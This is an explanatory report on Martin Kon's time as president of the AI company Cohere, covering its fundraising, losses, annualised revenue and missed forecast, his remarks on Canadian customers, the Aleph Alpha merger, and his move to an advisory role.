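Cohere raised $500 million in July 2024 at a valuation of $5.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cohere raises $500 million in new funding*. Goldman (2024), in *A day after raising $500 million, AI startup Cohere told staff*, reported that the company was laying off about 20 people, between 5% and 7% of its workforce. Hiring more than made up for the layoffs over the year, and by December 2024 Cohere had 400 employees, up from 275 a year earlier. About half of them were engineers.

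In August 2025 Cohere announced another $500 million in funding at a valuation of $6.8 billion, in a round led by Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital. Some of the increase in valuation since July 2024 was probably the new cash. About two weeks earlier, Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere projects over US$200M in annualized revenue by year-end*, had relayed a report that Cohere was seeking up to $500 million at a valuation of $6.3 billion. If that figure excluded the new money, investors valued the existing business about 15% higher than in July 2024. The valuation had more than doubled between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

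Cohere's *Consolidated Balance Sheets*, filed with the German parliament's lobby register, show that its accumulated losses rose from $234.6 million at the end of 2023 to $653.9 million a year later, which implies a loss of about $419 million in 2024. Investors put in roughly $481 million during the year, but cash and short-term investments rose by only $34 million, to $280 million. At that rate of spending, the $280 million would have lasted until about August 2025, the month of Cohere's next funding round. Cohere could not have kept spending at that rate without raising more money, so fundraising was a large part of Kon's job.

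Cohere's head of communications, Josh Gartner, said that Kon had led the company through three large raises. Counting the round in June 2023, they brought in $1.27 billion of the more than $1.5 billion that Cohere had raised by August 2025. Kon deserves some credit, but how much is unclear, because Radical and Inovia already knew the company well and investors were putting money into AI companies generally.

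### Revenue and the missed forecast

Cohere's published balance sheet doesn't include revenue. Press reports give annualised revenue, which scales up a recent period to a full year, so for a growing company it is higher than what the company earned over the past year. Several of these figures come from unnamed people. Fortune reported two for the months around the start of 2024, one of them from The Information. The figure for early 2025 comes from Victor, Mascarenhas and Muppidi's *Cohere Boosts Revenue Pace to $70 Million on Overseas Growth*, and the one for May comes from Wang's *AI firm Cohere doubles annualized revenue to $100 million on enterprise focus* (2025).

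Cohere gave the October figure, as reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere to Offer Secondary Sale of Employee Shares* (2025). The figure for the end of 2025 in BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* comes from a memo to investors that CNBC obtained. "ARR" is annual recurring revenue, a similar measure that counts only income expected to repeat.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Source |
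|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $13 million | The Information, cited by Fortune |
| End of March 2024 | about $35 million | Person briefed on Cohere, cited by Fortune |
| Early 2025 | $70 million | Victor and colleagues |
| May 2025 | $100 million | Wang |
| October 2025 | $150 million | Bloomberg |
| End of 2025 | $240 million (recurring) | BetaKit |

The March 2024 figure of $35 million is doubtful. Victor and colleagues write that annualised revenue more than tripled between that month and the start of 2025, which would put the March figure below $24 million. Fortune received the higher figure while Cohere was reportedly preparing to raise money and critics were questioning its valuation, so the lower one is probably safer.

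Cohere's actual revenue in 2024 was much smaller than the headline figures. The company said in May 2025 that its monthly revenue had doubled since December, which suggests an annualised rate of about $50 million at the end of 2024. If the rate rose steadily from $13 million over the year, Cohere earned roughly $30 million in 2024. This is an estimate, but any plausible figure is small compared with the year's loss.

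It was also far less than Cohere had led investors to expect. BetaKit's *Cohere revenue reports paint mixed picture of growth* reported that a 2023 pitch deck forecast annualised revenue of $444.3 million by December 2024. *Cohere misses revenue forecast as adoption lags expectations* (Hemmadi, 2025) described the forecast as $450 million in sales during 2024, which would have been more ambitious. BetaKit's version is better supported because it gives an exact amount and a month.

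The Information, which obtained the deck, put the shortfall at 85%, using the $70 million rate from February 2025, two months after the target date. It blamed AI developers' slowness to sell applications that brought in revenue. Gartner replied that the expected growth was now arriving, "albeit slightly later than originally expected". That understated the delay, since even at the end of 2025, a year after the target date, Cohere had reached only a little over half of the forecast.

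Slow demand explains part of the miss. Hemmadi noted that businesses were adopting AI more slowly than consumers. But OpenAI and Anthropic sold to businesses as well as consumers and were making billions, so competitors were probably also winning customers Cohere had hoped for.

Growth picked up after Cohere changed its strategy in the third quarter of 2024 to concentrate on private deployments, in which a customer such as a bank or hospital runs the models in an environment reserved for its own use. Gomez explained in a memo at the end of the year that Cohere would build models tailored to customers rather than ever larger general ones. The company told Wang that private deployments made up about 85% of its business by May 2025, with margins reaching 80%. The later investor memo gave a lower average gross margin of 70% for 2025.

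In January 2025 Cohere also launched North, an application that helps office workers with tasks such as summarising documents. Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) and the South Korean company LG were among the first to test it. Other customers that year included Fujitsu, the software company Notion, the Saudi telecoms company STC and Ensemble Health Partners, which makes software for American hospitals. Oracle was both a customer and an investor, so its business is weaker evidence of demand than RBC's.

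In July 2025 Cohere told investors to expect more than $200 million in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and it beat that target after Kon stepped down. Kon shares the credit with his successors, because most of Cohere's revenue came from long-term contracts, some of which must have dated from his time as president.

The missed forecast and the recovery both happened while Kon oversaw revenue, so he shares responsibility for both. It isn't clear from the sources who drew up the forecast or which contracts Kon won. Gomez announced the new strategy, and other people built the products. Kon's own contribution therefore can't be separated from the company's results during his presidency.

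### "Canadian companies don't even call us"

Kon made his best-known public remarks as president on 15 February 2024 at the Empire Club, a Toronto speakers' forum. Explaining why almost all of Cohere's business came from abroad, he said that "Canadian companies don't even call us." His main example, reported by Hemmadi, was the telecoms industry. Deutsche Telekom, SK Telecom, Verizon and Vodafone had all shown interest in Cohere's technology, Kon said, but no Canadian carrier had called.

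Kon pointed to Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France as a contrast, saying that governments and large companies had supported them. He called on Canadian businesses and public bodies to adopt Canadian technology too. He said Cohere's press releases named San Francisco as well as Toronto because, while Americans did not care, Canadians took the company more seriously if it had a base in Silicon Valley, which he called "so sad."

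Kon was describing a real problem for Cohere, but he was also asking an audience of potential customers to buy from him. He did not say how many of the interested foreign companies, such as Vodafone and Verizon, had signed contracts. Mara Lederman, the chief operating officer of Signal 1, a Toronto company that makes AI tools for monitoring patients, gave a different explanation on the same panel. She said Canadian health care was more averse to risk than American health care and had less financial incentive to improve its service. By her explanation, Canadian buyers were slow to adopt new technology from anyone, and appealing to national loyalty would not help much.

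Even so, Cohere gained Canadian customers. RBC was testing North by May 2025, and that August Cohere named RBC and Bell, one of the carriers that had not called, as partners. By October 2026, TD Bank was also a customer, and Bell's investment arm was putting money into Cohere.

In December 2024 the federal government announced C$240 million to help Cohere obtain computing capacity (Department of Finance Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere to scale-up AI compute*, 2024). On 19 August 2025 two ministers signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere to explore using its AI in the public service (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). The memorandum was not binding, so it did not commit the government to buy anything. The announcement quoted Gomez and did not mention Kon.

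All this is close to what Kon had asked for, but there is no evidence that his remarks caused it. Cohere had a better product for banks and telecoms companies by 2025, and the government had its own reasons to want a Canadian supplier.

### Sovereign AI and the merger with Aleph Alpha

The term for those reasons is sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or organisation can run under its own control, without depending on a foreign supplier. Gomez has been its main advocate at Cohere. In June 2026, after the American government moved to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model, he told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that a country needs to "fully control" its AI. He said few countries could afford to own every part of the technology, so democracies should back a small number of "champions" and share capacity. Nolan pointed out that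 "sovereign AI" has no settled definition, which lets governments and companies claim progress without doing much.

At the Empire Club, Kon argued more narrowly that Canadians should support a Canadian company. In his reported remarks, he did not argue that depending on foreign AI was dangerous. He was due to speak at a conference on European technological sovereignty on 26 May 2025, in a session about what people would regret not acting on, but the conference's speaker page does not include his remarks. In March 2026 he was on the programme at MWC Barcelona for sessions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. His reported remarks from 2024 onwards include nothing on AI risk or regulation comparable to what he told Maclean's and VentureBeat in 2023.

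On 24 April 2026, two years after Kon held up Aleph Alpha as an example, Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced that they had agreed to combine. Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) includes a commitment of €500 million (about $600 million) from the companies of Schwarz Group, a large European retailer and a major investor in Aleph Alpha. The Canadian and German governments backed the deal.

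Hemmadi (2026) reported in April that the combined company would have its headquarters in Canada and remain Canadian-owned. By the time Cohere announced a definitive agreement on 16 September, the plan was for two headquarters, in Toronto and Berlin, and more than 1,000 employees. The deal still needed final regulatory approvals.

On 29 October 2026, Cohere then announced the first part of its Series E, a much larger funding round. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that Cohere hoped to raise up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Bloomberg's figure of $20.5 billion looks lower mainly because it is in American dollars and excludes the new money. Cohere would not say how much investors had already committed, though its finance chief said the first part included "most of it".

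The Canadian government agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion in Cohere. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the company plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and will invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030. In 2023 Kon had warned that Canadian AI companies could move their legal home to the United States.

Cohere also said that it had 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. That implies about 15 in the autumn of 2025, shortly after Kon stepped down. The count probably leaves out small users of Cohere's API, but it suggests that Cohere's revenue in Kon's last year as president depended on a few large contracts.

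### Stepping down

Hemmadi first reported on 28 August 2025 that Kon was stepping down as president. Gartner said Kon had decided to step away from the role but would keep his board seat, become a senior adviser and stay involved in daily operations. BetaKit's *Cohere president Martin Kon stepping down, remains “key member” of the team* quotes a similar company statement. Cohere did not say whether it had appointed a replacement.

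Unnamed sources told Hemmadi that Cohere had discussed Kon's possible departure with investors. This does not contradict the company's account, because investors putting in $500 million would expect to hear that the executive in charge of revenue and fundraising might leave, whoever first raised the idea. The discussions could also mean that the company or its investors wanted a change. Kon's board seat and advisory role make a serious falling-out less likely, but companies often make such arrangements to smooth a departure, so they do not show who made the decision.

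Cohere changed much of its top management that month:

- Joelle Pineau, formerly head of AI research at Meta, became its first chief AI officer.
- François Chadwick, a former acting finance chief of Uber, became its first chief financial officer.
- Phil Blunsom moved up from chief scientist to chief technology officer, replacing Saurabh Baji, who left.
- Sara Hooker, head of the non-profit research lab, announced that she would leave in September.
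- Patrick Pichette of Inovia Capital was to join the board.

Chadwick's appointment affected Kon most. Cohere announced it with the funding round, before the news about Kon, and put Chadwick in charge of both finance and business operations. A chief operating officer would normally run business operations, so Cohere had handed over part of Kon's job before his departure became public. This suggests the change was at least partly planned. The missed revenue forecast had become public only three months earlier, but none of the reports on Kon's departure gives it as a reason.

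### Adviser and director

By March 2026 Kon's title had changed from senior adviser to President Emeritus and Strategic Advisor. "Emeritus" means he keeps the title of president as an honour but no longer does the job. Some pages, including an older MWC Barcelona biography, still call him president and chief operating officer. The newer biography credits Cohere with "over $150 million revenue". This matches the annualised figure from October 2025, so it should not be read as revenue earned in a year.

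When Kon stepped down, he was already advising the private equity firm KKR and Akkadian Ventures, a venture capital firm in San Francisco. The reports do not give his start dates. His 2026 biography does not mention either firm, so it is unclear whether he still advises them.

No single person has taken over Kon's work at Cohere. Chadwick oversees finance and business operations. Frank O'Dowd, the chief revenue and commercial officer, oversees sales and relations with customers and partners, according to Exa's *Cohere Executives* (2026). The list was compiled by software, so it is weak evidence, but it is dated 1 December 2026 and includes no president or chief operating officer. Ilhan Scheer, co-chief executive of Aleph Alpha, will become chief operating officer when the merger closes.

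Other executives now also represent the company to governments. *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), Cohere's July entry in the Bundestag lobby register, lists Gomez, Pineau, Chadwick, co-founder Ivan Zhang and the head of corporate affairs, Melika Carroll, as authorised to represent the company. Kon's absence from the list fits an advisory role but does not show whether he has kept his board seat, because the register does not list directors.

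It is unclear whether Kon is still on Cohere's board in December 2026. The latest evidence that he was a director is his MWC Barcelona biography from March. Large investors often ask for board seats, so the Series E may have changed the board, and the merger could change it again. No source lists the board's members after the October round, and none reports that Kon has left.
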